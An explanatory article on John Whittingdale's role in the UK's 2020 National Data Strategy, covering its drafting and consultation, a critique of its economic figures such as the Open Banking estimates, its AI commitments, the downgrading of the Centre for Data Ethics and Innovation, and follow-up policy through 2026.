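# John Whittingdale and the UK National Data Strategy of 2020

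## Whittingdale's post and how the strategy was made

The National Data Strategy is a policy paper on how the United Kingdom should collect, share, protect and profit from data. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), which was then responsible for data policy across the economy, published it on 9 September 2020. The country was six months into the coronavirus pandemic and less than four months from the end of the post-Brexit transition period, during which EU law still applied in the UK. John Whittingdale was the department's minister for data at the time.

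Whittingdale is a Conservative who has sat in the House of Commons since 1992. His official biography, the UK government's *The Rt Hon Sir John Whittingdale OBE MP*, dates his service as Minister of State for Media and Data from February 2020 to September 2021. He knew the ground. He had chaired the Commons committee that scrutinises the department for ten years, and had then run the department itself as Secretary of State from May 2015 to July 2016. In 2020 he came back a rank lower: a minister of state works under a secretary of state, who sits in the Cabinet and answers for the whole department, and that was Oliver Dowden. (He returned to the data brief once more, for part of 2023.)

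Whittingdale was Minister for "Media and Data" from the start, and DCMS (2020) used that title in the list of ministerial portfolios it published on 17 February. His predecessor, Nigel Adams, was already responsible for "Data and the National Archives", according to the UK government's *Minister of State (Minister for Sport, Media and Creative Industries)*. Whittingdale's responsibilities, listed in the UK government's *Minister of State (Minister for Media and Data)*, also included EU and international strategy and the approach to trade deals, so he handled both data and the department's side of Brexit.

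Whittingdale was not responsible for digital policy or AI. In February 2020 DCMS gave "Digital and Tech Policy" to Caroline Dinenage and did not list AI in any minister's portfolio. The UK government's undated page for Matt Warman's role, *Parliamentary Under Secretary of State (Minister for Digital Infrastructure)*, lists "Tech growth policy and AI", so Warman evidently took on AI at some point before September 2021. Whittingdale's data brief also shrank in July 2020, when the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, moved responsibility for the government's own use of data from DCMS to the Cabinet Office, according to Computer Weekly's *Whittingdale and Warman ousting completes reshuffle of every digital, data and tech*. Two months later DCMS published the National Data Strategy, which devoted one of its missions to the government's use of data.

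### Two years of preparation

Whittingdale inherited the project. On 13 June 2018 Theresa May, then Prime Minister, asked Matt Hancock, then Digital Secretary, to produce a strategy that would unlock the power of data in the economy and in government "while building public confidence in its use". The request appears in a few lines near the end of DCMS's press release *Huge boost to UK’s data capability*, which is mostly about AI degrees and a new data ethics body. The request already paired growth with trust, as the title of one of the strategy's missions later did.

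A year later, on 10 June 2019, the department published DCMS's *National Data Strategy open call for evidence*, which asked 54 questions about people, government and the economy and closed on 14 July. Officials received 105 responses, two-thirds of them from businesses. Over the summer they held 22 roundtables in cities from Bristol to Belfast, according to DCMS's *Call for evidence and roundtable engagement summaries*, though the strategy itself gives the number as 20. Respondents did not agree on terminology or on what counts as a data skill, and data in manufacturing did not come up. People at the roundtables agreed that the country was getting less from its data than it could. They blamed poor standards, old software, a shortage of skills, and a "fear of privacy issues and negative thinking" that kept datasets closed by default.

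Computer Weekly's *UK government publishes guidance for national data strategy* reported that the government then planned to hold a full consultation in autumn 2019 and publish a final strategy in 2020. The consultation came almost a year late. By July 2020 Parliament was asking whether the strategy would appear that year. Whittingdale (2020), the data minister, replied in *Data Protection* on 20 July that the government was committed to "an ambitious, pro-growth National Data Strategy" and aimed to publish it in 2020.

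### What the department published

DCMS's *National Data Strategy* (2020) calls data "notoriously hard to define" but defines it as "information about people, things and systems". This includes names and addresses, biometrics, population statistics, administrative records about businesses and public services, locations, the weather, and data from sensors in connected devices. The law covers paper records too, but the strategy concentrates on digital ones. The definition is wide enough to include both a bus timetable and a patient's medical record, although data protection law is far more relevant to the medical record.

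On this definition DCMS built four pillars, meaning the conditions for using data well:

- **Foundations:** data is fit for purpose, in standard formats, on modern systems, and people can find and reuse it.
- **Skills:** schools and universities teach people to work with data, and they can go on learning through their lives.
- **Availability:** organisations can appropriately access, move and reuse data, including across borders with proper protection.
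- **Responsibility:** those who use data do so in a way that is lawful, secure, fair, ethical, sustainable and accountable.

The five missions are the areas where the government meant to act first. Some of the promises under them come from the strategy and others from the UK government's launch press release, *Government publishes new strategy to kickstart data revolution across the UK*. The promise on security comes from its *UK National Data Strategy consultation*. A year later, ministers reported on progress in the government's *National Data Strategy monitoring and evaluation framework* (2021).

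| Mission | One commitment, September 2020 | Progress reported, September 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unlocking the value of data across the economy | Primary legislation to boost Smart Data | A progress report by the Smart Data Working Group |
| 2. Securing a pro-growth and trusted data regime | Work with regulators on timely, simple and practical guidance | A consultation on reforming data protection law |
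| 3. Transforming government's use of data | A Government Chief Data Officer | A Chief Data Officer in post at the new Central Digital and Data Office |
| 4. Ensuring the security and resilience of data infrastructure | A decision on whether existing arrangements for managing security risks suffice | Design work on a framework for scrutinising investment in the sector |
| 5. Championing the international flow of data | An independent UK capability for international data transfers | Launch of that capability, and a list of priority countries |

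Smart Data schemes let customers have the data a firm holds about them shared securely with an authorised third party, as Open Banking does with bank accounts. Some commitments are much firmer than others. Anyone can check whether a Chief Data Officer is in post, but the fourth mission commits the government only to reaching a decision. The government had promised a law on Smart Data but listed no bill among the first year's achievements.

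### Why a published strategy was still "imminent"

In November 2020, two months after the strategy's publication, Whittingdale spoke at the summit of the Open Data Institute, a body that promotes open and trustworthy use of data. Computer Weekly's report of the speech, *DCMS's Whittingdale*, described the strategy as "imminent" and said he had promised it "in due course". The magazine used the word "imminent" again in December, in an article on another of his speeches.

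The government itself presented the strategy it published in September as a framework for comment. Dowden wrote in the foreword that it was "not the final answer", and the press release described a consultation to shape the "final National Data Strategy document". DCMS's *National Data Strategy* (2020), a slide deck with the same title as the strategy, listed a "future publication" among the next steps, with its scope still "to be set with Ministers". Whittingdale told the November summit that the strategy was a "broad framework" and asked for views on it.

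The consultation had 19 questions. Four were about whether the strategy had the right priorities and whom it might affect, and the other 15 covered the missions. On launch day, Dowden (2020), in *National Data Strategy*, told Parliament that the consultation would run for 12 weeks, which meant it would end on 2 December. The department then extended it to 13 weeks, as the UK government's *UK National Data Strategy (NDS) consultation* (2020) confirms. On the new closing day, 9 December, Whittingdale told a conference run by techUK, the technology industry's trade association, that officials would go through the submissions.

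The government had promised a response in early 2021, but it came on 18 May. Whittingdale (2021), in *Public Consultation on the National Data Strategy and Data Sharing Code*, reported 282 unique responses from the public sector, civil society, industry, universities and members of the public, and told the House that they had confirmed the framework as "fit for purpose". This was the government's assessment of its own plan, based on responses from people who had chosen to write in. The first question had asked respondents to rate their agreement with the priorities on a five-point scale, but Whittingdale's statement included no figure for how many agreed.

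Whittingdale promised "focused updates" on particular missions instead of a rewritten final strategy, and the government published no such rewrite while he was in office. It turned to carrying out the September 2020 discussion draft, which had become the strategy.

### The Forum and the monitoring framework

The May response also announced a National Data Strategy Forum, a series of discussions with people outside government. Whittingdale co-chaired it with Sue Daley, director for technology and innovation at the industry association techUK. techUK had asked for a body of this kind in its submission, as it noted in *Government launches its response to the National Data Strategy*.

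The first meeting took place online on 22 June 2021. More than 30 people attended, and Whittingdale wrote in *National Data Strategy Forum* that public trust came up in all six breakout discussions. Some participants also objected to what they saw as a false choice between responsible use and exciting innovation. Whittingdale set the group three tasks: to develop joint programmes of work, to help engage the public about the potential benefits of data use, and to help shape the strategy's future. The second task is a little odd given what he had just heard. Telling people about benefits is one way to build trust, but it does nothing about the practices that respondents to the 2019 call for evidence had said undermined it, such as data breaches and the resale of data.

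On 10 September 2021, a year after publishing the strategy, the government issued its monitoring framework, and this time Whittingdale signed the foreword. Under the framework, officials would follow the delivery of the missions, track the general state of data use through a set of indicators, and evaluate whether the missions worked. Whittingdale (2021), in *National Data Strategy Monitoring and Evaluation Update*, told Parliament that no government had produced such a set of indicators for UK data use before, and opened a 12-week call for evidence to help develop them.

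The UK government wanted about three indicators for each of ten areas: the strategy's four pillars and six benefits it expected from better use of data. Officials had found none for data foundations, productivity, public services or fairness. Data availability was the only area with any measure that they rated with high confidence. They also declined to set targets, reasonably arguing that with so little evidence any target would be "at best arbitrary" and might push people towards the wrong things. Without a productivity indicator, the government could not tell, a year in, whether the strategy was raising productivity, which was among the first benefits it had claimed for data.

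### How much of it was Whittingdale's

Whittingdale, the data minister, was barely visible at the launch. Dowden alone signed the foreword, and he also gave the speech, from an Ocado grocery warehouse in Erith. Both included the line about data as an opportunity and not a threat. The government's press release quoted Dowden, the government's chief scientific adviser, a Cambridge economist and a manager from Amazon Web Services, among others, but not Whittingdale. The foreword to the consultation response, published the following May, was also Dowden's, as Computer Weekly's *Government response to National Data Strategy consultation depicts data as ‘asset’* shows.

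There is also no evidence that Whittingdale drafted the text. Officials drew the pillars largely from evidence they had gathered in 2019, before his appointment. He did have some part in the early discussions. The DMA, a marketing trade body, wrote in *UK Government Responds to National Data Strategy Consultation* that it had attended an "initial Ministerial scoping roundtable" with him and Dowden. Dowden's launch speech, *Digital Secretary launches National Data Strategy at London Tech Week's Global Leaders*, also repeated the words "ambitious, pro-growth" from Whittingdale's July answer, calling the strategy "an ambitious, pro-growth declaration of intent". This was probably the department's stock phrase, which both men used.

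Whittingdale's visible work on the strategy came mostly before and after its launch. He answered to Parliament for it, spoke for it at conferences during the consultation, reported the results, and led the Forum and the follow-up. He did not have the final say on delivery, because the government gave "ultimate accountability" for that to a steering group drawn from across Whitehall.

Within a week of the monitoring framework, Johnson reshuffled the government and removed Whittingdale, Warman and Dinenage, while Dowden left the department to become co-chairman of the Conservative Party. Whittingdale had tweeted on the strategy's anniversary that he was proud of it. In his farewell, which Computer Weekly reproduced, he singled out public service broadcasting and "reforming our data laws using our new Brexit freedom", but did not mention the strategy.

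## Data as an economic asset

The economic case for the National Data Strategy is that the UK already holds a great deal of valuable data and uses too little of it. DCMS described data as "a non-depletable resource in theory". Any number of companies can use the same bus timetable, for example. DCMS also argued that data gains value when people link datasets and reuse them for new purposes. *Data Mobility* (2018), a report for the department by the consultancy Ctrl-Shift, gives the example of satellite navigation, which became possible only when someone combined maps with location data.

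But DCMS said much of this data never reaches the people who could use it. Some firms hoard data, and a few large ones control much of the supply. Public bodies use inconsistent formats. Often nobody is sure who has the right to use which data, and cautious managers find it safer not to share it. An organisation that pays to collect and maintain a dataset may also see little of the benefit when others use it. DCMS concluded that the market would not fix all of these problems and that the government should sometimes intervene.

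The argument is strongest in cases like Transport for London, which publishes live travel information that developers use to build journey planners. DCMS cited an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that this saves travellers time worth up to £130 million a year. Transport for London has no competitors, and the positions of its trains are not confidential. Most of the data that DCMS hoped to make available is harder to share, because it belongs to private firms or describes people.

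### What a firm keeps and what a country gains

Data is what economists call non-rival, meaning that one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else, but a firm can still make it scarce by restricting access. Data can therefore be an asset in two senses, and DCMS used the word in both. Customer records are an asset to a firm partly because its competitors do not have them. Ctrl-Shift observed that organisations had learned to value this exclusive access, and so kept a high proportion of personal data in silos. The same records can be worth more to the country as more people use them, so a policy that raises their value to the country may lower their value to the firm.

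Externalities are a further reason to expect too little sharing. An externality is an effect on someone outside a transaction that the price does not reflect. London Economics, which did the economic analysis for Ctrl-Shift, gave the example of public health, where patients who share their data can improve diagnosis for patients who shared nothing. People who consider only their own benefit will share less than would be best for society. London Economics added that externalities can be negative, in which case people share too much. DCMS emphasised undersharing, and warned in the strategy that "withholding data can negatively impact society".

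Forcing firms to share data can discourage them from collecting it. Suppose a company can spend £10 million on a dataset that will earn it £12 million as long as its rivals do not have it. If everyone had the data, it would be worth £30 million to the country, but the company would earn only £8 million. Once the dataset exists, the country gains by making the company share it. But a company that expects to be forced to share will not spend the £10 million, and then nobody will have the data.

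DCMS warned that "heavy-handed intervention" could weaken the incentive to collect and maintain data, and wrote of balancing that incentive against wide use. It also suggested forms of partial access that let a firm keep some of its advantage. A firm might share data only with accredited users or within a group of partners, or it might release synthetic data, meaning artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones. DCMS did not offer a way to tell which datasets firms would go on collecting if they were forced to share them. It left that to a policy framework, which it promised to build "in the coming months" and published more than fourteen months later.

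Economic theory is also inconclusive. London Economics expected data sharing to encourage innovation in markets where a few firms dominate, but thought it might discourage innovation where competition is already strong, because successful innovators would earn less. It noted that empirical findings conflict even on this. Making it easier to switch supplier can also help the dominant firm if most customers want to move to it.

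### Tracing the figures

To support the argument, DCMS cited an estimate from the research firm IDC that the data economy was worth about 4% of GDP in 2020. IDC counted direct, indirect and induced effects, so the total includes knock-on activity in other industries as well as sales of data products. By the same measure, the UK data economy roughly doubled between 2013 and 2020, from €43.8 billion to €89.7 billion. These figures are evidence that the sector is large and growing, but they don't measure how much more the country would earn if organisations shared more data.

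DCMS also reported that the UK exported £190 billion of digitally delivered services in 2018, or 67% of all its service exports. The Office for National Statistics, which produced the figure, classifies these services by how the seller delivers them. If a London lawyer emails advice to a client in New York, the whole fee counts, although the client is paying for legal judgement and not for data. DCMS reasonably used the figure to show that trade relies on data crossing borders, but it doesn't measure the value of the data.

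The estimate that bears most directly on the argument is a 1.4% increase in GDP, equal to £27.8 billion in 2017, from making personal data easier to move between firms. DCMS took it from Ctrl-Shift and described it as based on "observed productivity and efficiency increases" after the introduction of Open Banking, the Smart Data scheme for bank accounts. Ctrl-Shift had called it "illustrative". London Economics arrived at it in three steps:

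1. It took a 2018 estimate by the consultancy CEBR that Open Banking adds £1.069 billion to GDP, and divided it by the size of retail and business banking, about £37 billion. The result was a gain of about 2.9% for that sector.
2. It adjusted this rate for the rest of the economy, using earlier Ctrl-Shift research on how many data-based relationships people have with different kinds of business.
3. It applied the adjusted rate to the whole of GDP. The 1.4% result implies that the average sector would gain about half as much, in proportion, as banking.

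The calculation therefore rests on one estimate for one industry. The competition regulator only ordered the banks to open up their data in 2017, and Ctrl-Shift's report came out in July 2018, so there was very little to observe. CEBR's figure came from lower risk premiums on lending, an effect that may have no equivalent in industries such as energy or telecoms. London Economics acknowledged that it made no detailed assumptions about individual sectors. It also left out the effects of innovation, so the true figure could be higher as well as lower.

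The most misleading number in the strategy is its estimate of Open Banking's benefit to consumers. DCMS wrote that the scheme had "over one million users" and put its annual benefit at £12 billion for consumers, plus £6 billion for small and medium-sized businesses. Dividing the consumer figure by the number of users gives about £12,000 per user per year. The source of that figure, *Consumer Priorities for Open Banking* (Reynolds, Chidley and colleagues, 2019), estimated what people could gain if every consumer took up every product in its model, many of which were barely available at the time. That came to about £230 per person. If the first million users had each gained £230, the total would have been £230 million, about 2% of the £12 billion in the strategy.

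Reynolds and colleagues estimated the potential benefit to consumers at £12 billion without modelling how providers would respond. They pointed out that some providers might raise other prices to recover lost revenue. About £3.6 billion of the total came from better deals on current accounts. A customer who pays £50 less in overdraft charges gains £50, but the bank loses £50, so a benefit to consumers is not the same as economic growth.

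Open Banking Limited's *Unlocking the everyday* (2026), with analysis by the accounting firm EY, provided better evidence. It put the value of Open Banking at about £2 billion a year, of which £1.4 billion came from small businesses that automate their bookkeeping and invoicing. Open Banking had more than 17 million active user connections by then. The £2 billion is about a ninth of the £18 billion that DCMS had cited almost six years earlier, even though it comes from the body that runs the scheme, which has an incentive to find a high number. EY expected £7.4 billion a year after five more years and £43 billion at full adoption, though it offered its adoption estimates only as a rough guide.

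The Department for Business and Trade's *Potential economic impact of future Smart Data use cases* (2026) estimates that four Smart Data schemes across several sectors could add £9.6 billion a year to GDP by 2043, or 0.34% of GDP in 2024. Ctrl-Shift's 1.4% is about four times as large, but it covers the whole economy, so the two do not contradict each other. The newer estimate is the better guide to policy because the researchers interviewed and surveyed people and modelled particular uses of data instead of scaling up from banking.

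### Whittingdale, his critics and the question of trust

Whittingdale made the case for data more bluntly than the strategy did. "The negative side has had too much attention," he told the Open Data Institute's summit in November 2020, as Computer Weekly reported. He thought the national press had concentrated on hacking, phishing and stolen data, but that the pandemic was changing this because people had seen data put to good use. He also thought the thefts showed that data is "very valuable". That argument confuses the two kinds of asset. A stolen customer list is valuable to the thief, but it does not follow that the country would gain if firms shared such lists more widely.

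Whittingdale's statement to Parliament in May 2021 was more careful. He reported that many respondents to the consultation wanted to stop seeing data use "primarily as a threat to be managed". They wanted the country to recognise data as an asset that could bring economic and public benefits if "used responsibly". The word "primarily" implied that data use could still be a threat. Dowden had drawn a starker contrast between opportunity and threat in his foreword, though he too promised to take the risks seriously. The respondents were commenting on a document that opened with Dowden's version of this view, so their agreement is weak evidence that it had wide support beforehand.

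Jeni Tennison, then chief executive of the Open Data Institute, disagreed with Whittingdale's approach at a press conference before the same summit. She said the institute was positive about data, but "there is the potential for harm". She wanted trustworthiness and ethics built into the strategy, not treated as "nice-to-haves". The institute had discussed its response with the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Institute for Government and the Royal Statistical Society.

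Misuse of data is an economic problem as well as an ethical one. If people expect organisations to misuse their data, they will withhold it or give false answers, leaving less usable data to share. Trust varies widely between types of organisation. In a 2020 survey that DCMS cited as evidence for the strategy, 73% of people trusted the NHS and healthcare providers, and 3% trusted marketing and advertising companies.

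The department largely accepted the point about trust. DCMS's *National Data Strategy Mission 1 Policy Framework* (2021), promised in the strategy, lists a lack of trust among the people the data describes as a major barrier to sharing. It also offers a technical answer to privacy concerns in OpenSAFELY, a platform for analysing health records. Approved researchers can run their code inside secure data centres, across the records of 55 million patients, without access to the records themselves. This protects confidentiality, but it does not give patients a say in which research they are helping.

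People may also lose out when firms use their data lawfully. London Economics warned that richer data lets firms charge each customer the most they are willing to pay, which can make the economy more efficient but leave consumers as a group worse off. It still expected consumers to gain on balance from well-aimed intervention, mostly at the expense of businesses that kept the data to themselves. In the strategy, DCMS replied more generally that people should be able to choose whether and how to share their data, and that the government would keep data protection standards high.

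### What missions one and three produced

DCMS published the mission one framework on 24 November 2021, two months after Whittingdale left office. It covers data that businesses and charities hold, and draws on research by the consultancy Frontier Economics, which found five barriers to sharing: weak incentives, legal risk, lack of knowledge, high costs, and commercial or ethical worries. In a survey by the Open Data Institute and YouGov, 39% of businesses said legal risk or data protection stopped them from sharing more data.

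DCMS started from a presumption in favour of sharing data for public benefit, but only "where this outweighs the costs or risks". Officials still have to weigh each case, so the presumption has little effect. DCMS also listed six levers and the circumstances in which the government would consider each, which is more useful. The government could spread knowledge, cut costs, reduce risks, improve incentives, lighten regulation or, where other measures had failed or probably would, make sharing compulsory.

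DCMS then matched the levers to seven priorities, including common data standards, privacy-enhancing technologies and support for data intermediaries (organisations that manage sharing on behalf of others). It did not assign compulsion to any of them. This fits its worry about incentives but is hard to reconcile with the evidence. Open Banking, the success DCMS relied on most, exists because a regulator ordered banks to take part. The framework also cites a government finding that firms in some key markets had failed to agree on standards for sharing customer data, because established companies would bear the costs while customers and new entrants got the benefits.

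The framework was also broad. When DCMS asked in the 2020 consultation which sectors had most to gain from better access to data, respondents tended to answer that all of them did. DCMS chose measures that apply across the economy, and conceded that it still needed "a more systematic assessment" of where the opportunities lay and how large they were. Many of its commitments were to consider, explore or map something. One firmer measure, from the October 2021 Budget, extended tax relief for research to cover the cost of data and cloud computing.

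Mission three, on the government's own data, was easier in one respect, because a department does not lose customers when it shares a dataset with another department. DCMS listed largely the same obstacles that participants in the 2019 roundtables had named, from old software to fear of the risks. Its best example of what sharing could do was the list of people shielding from coronavirus, which central government, councils and private companies used to deliver more than four million support packages. By November 2021 the government had its Chief Data Officer, and the Office for National Statistics was still developing its Integrated Data Service, through which researchers would reach data from across government. Both steps were meant to prepare for better public services, but neither shows that services had improved.

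### The underground register and Smart Data in 2026

The National Underground Asset Register is a good test of when it makes sense to compel data sharing. It combines records of buried pipes and cables so that workers can see what is under a road before they dig it up. In the strategy, DCMS valued a national version at £245 million a year or more. The UK government's *Measuring the economic, social and environmental value of public sector location data* attributes the benefits to lower repair costs, faster work on site, and planners and data managers spending less time exchanging records.

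Each company that refuses to join makes the register less useful to everyone else and digging less safe. Some owners of pipes and cables had asked the government to make participation compulsory. Compulsory sharing is unlikely to discourage companies from keeping these records, because a water company needs to know where its pipes are whether or not it has to share the map. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since given the register a statutory basis and created powers to require owners to supply their records.

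The 2025 Act also provided the long-promised powers to make firms take part in Smart Data schemes. On 26 March 2026 the Department for Business and Trade published a plan for using these powers, which Regulation Tomorrow's *Smart Data 2035* (2026) summarises. The department will invest at least £36 million by March 2029 and aims for at least five active schemes by 2030 and at least 20 by 2035. The government also plans to move oversight of Open Banking to the Financial Conduct Authority, according to WiredGov's *Government Smart Data Strategy Published*.

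The powers matter because voluntary experiments had reached their limit. The UK government's *Smart Data Challenge Prize* report found that innovators could build and test prototypes quickly, but could not scale them without real data and live systems, which only the firms holding the data can provide. Ministers can now require those firms to take part, but they still have to decide in which sectors. *UK’s Department for Business and Trade seeks input on Smart Data* (Duncan, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the department asked for evidence on possible uses in agri-food, property, retail, trade and transport. DCMS had asked the public much the same question in 2020.

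## Data as the raw material of AI

DCMS expected part of the economic gain from data to come through artificial intelligence. Most modern AI uses machine learning, in which developers give a computer examples instead of rules, and it finds patterns to apply to new cases. To build a system that detects skin cancer, they might train it on thousands of photographs that doctors have labelled as cancerous or harmless. If the doctors mislabelled many of them, the system will learn their mistakes. If almost all the patients had pale skin, it will probably do worse on dark skin. If twenty hospitals store their photographs in different formats, the developers may spend months converting files before training the system.

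In the strategy's chapter on data foundations, DCMS wrote that AI gives poor or inaccurate results, and that the benefits arrive late, when the source data "is not fit for purpose". It cited a report by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), the expert body on AI and data-driven technology that the government had set up in 2018. The same chapter reported that 92 of the 117 NHS trusts with electronic records were using at least 21 different systems between them, which is a good example of the problem, although DCMS did not apply it to AI.

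DCMS treated better AI as one of many benefits of better data, and none of the strategy's five missions was about AI. Edgar Whitley, who teaches data governance at the London School of Economics, pointed out that DCMS wanted the UK at the leading edge while describing basic practice that fell well short. He feared that weak basic skills would hold back the country's ambitions for AI. He made these points in evidence to an informal group of MPs and peers, published in APPG AI's *Data Governance in the Post-Brexit Era* (2021).

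At the same meeting, Chris Francis of the software company SAP distinguished between buying AI that is already trained, such as speech recognition, and training tools on a firm's own data. He expected the second to do more for a firm's competitive advantage. The distinction limits DCMS's argument, because a firm's own records matter most when it trains its own tools. A buyer of ready-made speech recognition depends on the seller's training data, which need not come from the UK.

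Tennison, of the Open Data Institute, told the group that DCMS had written almost nothing about the organisations that collect, maintain and share data, such as the medical database UK Biobank. AI researchers depend on these organisations, and she wanted the government to fund the public ones properly.

### The AI commitments

The largest sum for AI in the strategy was £13 million for conversion courses, which are postgraduate degrees in AI and data science for people who studied other subjects. DCMS had already announced the money in June 2020, to support at least 2,500 places, with the first courses starting that autumn. Up to 1,000 students from diverse backgrounds would share £10 million in scholarships, and universities and companies would add £11 million.

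DCMS also promised £2.6 million to help companies develop AI tools against online harms such as child sexual abuse and hate speech. Five months later, DCMS's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) described this as a project to remove barriers to data sharing. Officials would model how common formats and data trusts, in which an independent body looks after data for others, could help firms detect harmful content. The two descriptions are compatible, because a company needs examples of hate speech to train a system to recognise it, and a small company may have few of its own.

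People often do not know when a public body has used an algorithm to help decide something about them, and research institutes had been pressing for more openness. DCMS wrote that the government would pilot approaches to algorithmic transparency with the CDEI "this year", meaning 2020, and then consider using them across the public sector. In February 2021 DCMS was still saying that the Government Digital Service would "explore" a suitable mechanism, and did not mention a pilot.

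The government published an algorithmic transparency standard in November 2021, after Whittingdale left office. It is a template in which a public body records what a tool does, why the body uses it and what data it takes in. In February 2024 ministers announced that government departments would have to use the standard. This was one of the strategy's more concrete results for AI, though a published record only helps if someone outside government reads it and can challenge the decision.

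DCMS's fourth commitment was to work through the Global Partnership on AI, an international body that the UK had joined as a founding member in June 2020. The UK co-chaired the partnership's working group on data governance. DCMS planned to use the group's expertise on sharing data across borders and its recommendations on responsible AI, but set no specific goal.

### Bias, discrimination and unsafe applications

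DCMS named three risks from algorithms, "human-introduced bias, discriminatory outcomes or unsafe applications", and wrote that the country had to mitigate them to get the benefits. It did not explain what would make an application unsafe. It said more about bias, and pointed to guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, on explaining AI decisions to the people they affect.

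Reducing bias can require more personal data. An employer that uses AI to rank job applicants cannot easily check whether the AI ranks disabled people lower without knowing which applicants are disabled. Adrian Weller, a member of the CDEI's board, told the APPG AI meeting that organisations should collect such data, and that many wrongly believed data protection law forbade it. His argument supports DCMS's view that withholding data can do harm. Collecting the data would also give employers more of the records that people have most reason to keep private.

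Whittingdale addressed these risks at techUK's Digital Ethics Summit on 9 December 2020. "We need to acknowledge there are risks," he said, according to Computer Weekly, and he listed the strategy's three risks in the same order and nearly the same words. He added, "These need to be addressed while supporting innovation and research." Only a month earlier, he had complained that the negative side of data got too much attention. The speech shows that he was willing to state the risks in public, but because he was repeating his department's text, it is weak evidence of how seriously he took them.

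According to the organiser's summary, techUK's *Digital Ethics Summit 2020 Day One* (2021), Whittingdale also stressed that public trust underpinned the strategy. He said people would not adopt digital technology without it, and praised the CDEI for "terrific work" that other countries could use.

The strategy does not mention advanced AI or people losing control of AI systems. This is unsurprising for 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and it is not evidence of Whittingdale's opinion, since there is no sign that he drafted the text. The government did give human control some attention. In its February 2021 reply to the Lords, DCMS discussed autonomous weapons, the difficulty of defining them, and the Ministry of Defence's position that existing international law was enough to govern them.

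### The CDEI's independence

The CDEI was the body best placed to warn the government about its own use of AI, so its status mattered. In the strategy, DCMS proposed that it monitor AI, work with partners, and test possible interventions. DCMS also promised to consider a statutory footing, which would have set out the CDEI's existence and duties in law and prevented ministers from abolishing it or rewriting those duties without new legislation. The consultation seemed to assume that statutory status would help, as it asked how this would "support the CDEI to deliver its remit".

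Whitley had doubts about the CDEI before ministers decided. He told the APPG AI meeting in January 2021 that DCMS seemed to be leaving the oversight of AI to bodies with "a clear incentive to encourage the use of data for AI purposes", among them the CDEI, the Alan Turing Institute and the Open Data Institute. He wondered how they would cope when the right answer was to restrict the use of data. His evidence about the CDEI was thin, because the aim he quoted, "to develop the right governance regime for data-driven technologies", does not call for unrestricted use. But his worry about incentives became more relevant in September 2021.

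In *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, Whittingdale (2021) announced on 10 September 2021 that the CDEI would not get a statutory footing "at this time" and would not have to report to Parliament separately from DCMS. Its "primary role" would be to put the government's data and AI policy into practice. It would work with organisations on trustworthy ways to govern data and AI, and remove barriers to innovation. It already had pilots in areas including recruitment, transport and social care.

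Whittingdale said that an internal review had shown a need for more active support for responsible innovation, and that he had listened to the public's views in the consultation, though he gave no figures for them. He then argued that the CDEI's existing status as an expert committee was adequate "given these new objectives". This reasoning is close to circular, because he gave the CDEI a job that did not need independence and then used that job as the reason for not making it independent. His statement left out AI monitoring, the first of the three functions in the strategy.

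There is a reasonable case for the decision. The CDEI had always been an advisory body, and the Information Commissioner's Office could still enforce data protection law against a government department. Practical help with a recruitment tool may also protect more applicants than another report on ethics. Whittingdale pointed out that Parliament could examine the CDEI's work like the rest of the department's work. But a body whose main job is to carry out the government's AI policy is poorly placed to tell Parliament that the policy is wrong.

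He also appointed a new advisory board, with Edwina Dunn, already the CDEI's deputy chair, as interim chair. According to techUK, Dunn had asked at the December 2020 summit whether people should do something with data merely because they can.

The government moved the CDEI to the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in 2023 and let the advisory board's term end that September. In February 2024, the government renamed the CDEI the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, a name that fit the job Whittingdale had given it. Ministers could make these changes without a vote in Parliament because the CDEI had no statutory footing.

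### Data and computing power

Twelve days after the CDEI decision, when Whittingdale was no longer in office, the government published its first national AI strategy. DCMS's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2021), the statement announcing it to Parliament, sets out three aims: to invest in what AI developers need, to spread AI through the whole economy, and to regulate it to protect the public without discouraging innovation. The first aim covers data to "train and deliver AI systems", along with computing power, skilled people, finance and customers. The 2020 strategy, by contrast, had treated data centres and cloud computing mainly as infrastructure to protect.

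By January 2025 computing power had become much more prominent. The Labour government, elected the previous year, published the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, in which the entrepreneur Matt Clifford made 50 recommendations and wrote that AI could be the government's "single biggest lever" for achieving its aims. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, presented the plan to the Commons and promised in *Artificial Intelligence Opportunities Action Plan* to expand the UK's publicly controlled computing capacity for AI at least twentyfold by 2030, and to create zones where developers could build data centres faster. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, puts the target for public investment in computing at £1.5 billion.

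The plan was also more specific about data. In 2020 DCMS mostly wanted to improve data for everyone and expected AI developers to benefit along with other users. Clifford proposed a National Data Library that would give AI researchers access to public sector data, including at least five "high impact" datasets, as A&O Shearman's *Government announces new AI Opportunities Action Plan* explains. The Open Data Institute's response, *Can the AI Opportunities Action Plan deliver*, welcomed the proposal to explore synthetic versions of sensitive datasets, which DCMS had also suggested in 2020.

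### Whittingdale on copyright

AI developers also train their systems on books, music, journalism and pictures that belong to other people. The 2020 strategy does not cover this. The word "copyright" appears only in the notice about reusing the document, and DCMS mentioned intellectual property only in passing, as something valuable to firms that the department should protect.

When Kyle presented the plan, Whittingdale, then a backbencher, asked whether the government's consultation would consider strengthening intellectual property protection "rather than weakening it". Clifford had recommended reforming the rules on text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of large amounts of material. The Prime Minister had spoken that morning of developing a clear and trusted copyright regime. Whittingdale said many in the creative industries thought the country already had one.

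Kyle called Whittingdale "a persistent advocate" on the issue and replied that if the law were satisfactory, there would not be so many court cases about it. He said the law was "struggling to keep up with the time in which we are living". He wanted to strengthen creators' rights, he said, but he did not say whether the consultation would include the option Whittingdale had asked about. The question shows that by 2025 Whittingdale did not think all data should be made more available for AI, though it is not evidence of what he thought in 2020.

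### The National Data Library in 2026

Labour promised a National Data Library in its 2024 manifesto, but for some time nobody seemed to know what it would be. The journalist James O'Malley kept asking people with links to DSIT and never got a clear answer. In *We finally (sort of) know what the National Data Library is*, he wrote that until recently it had been "mostly an intriguing name, backed by little of substance".

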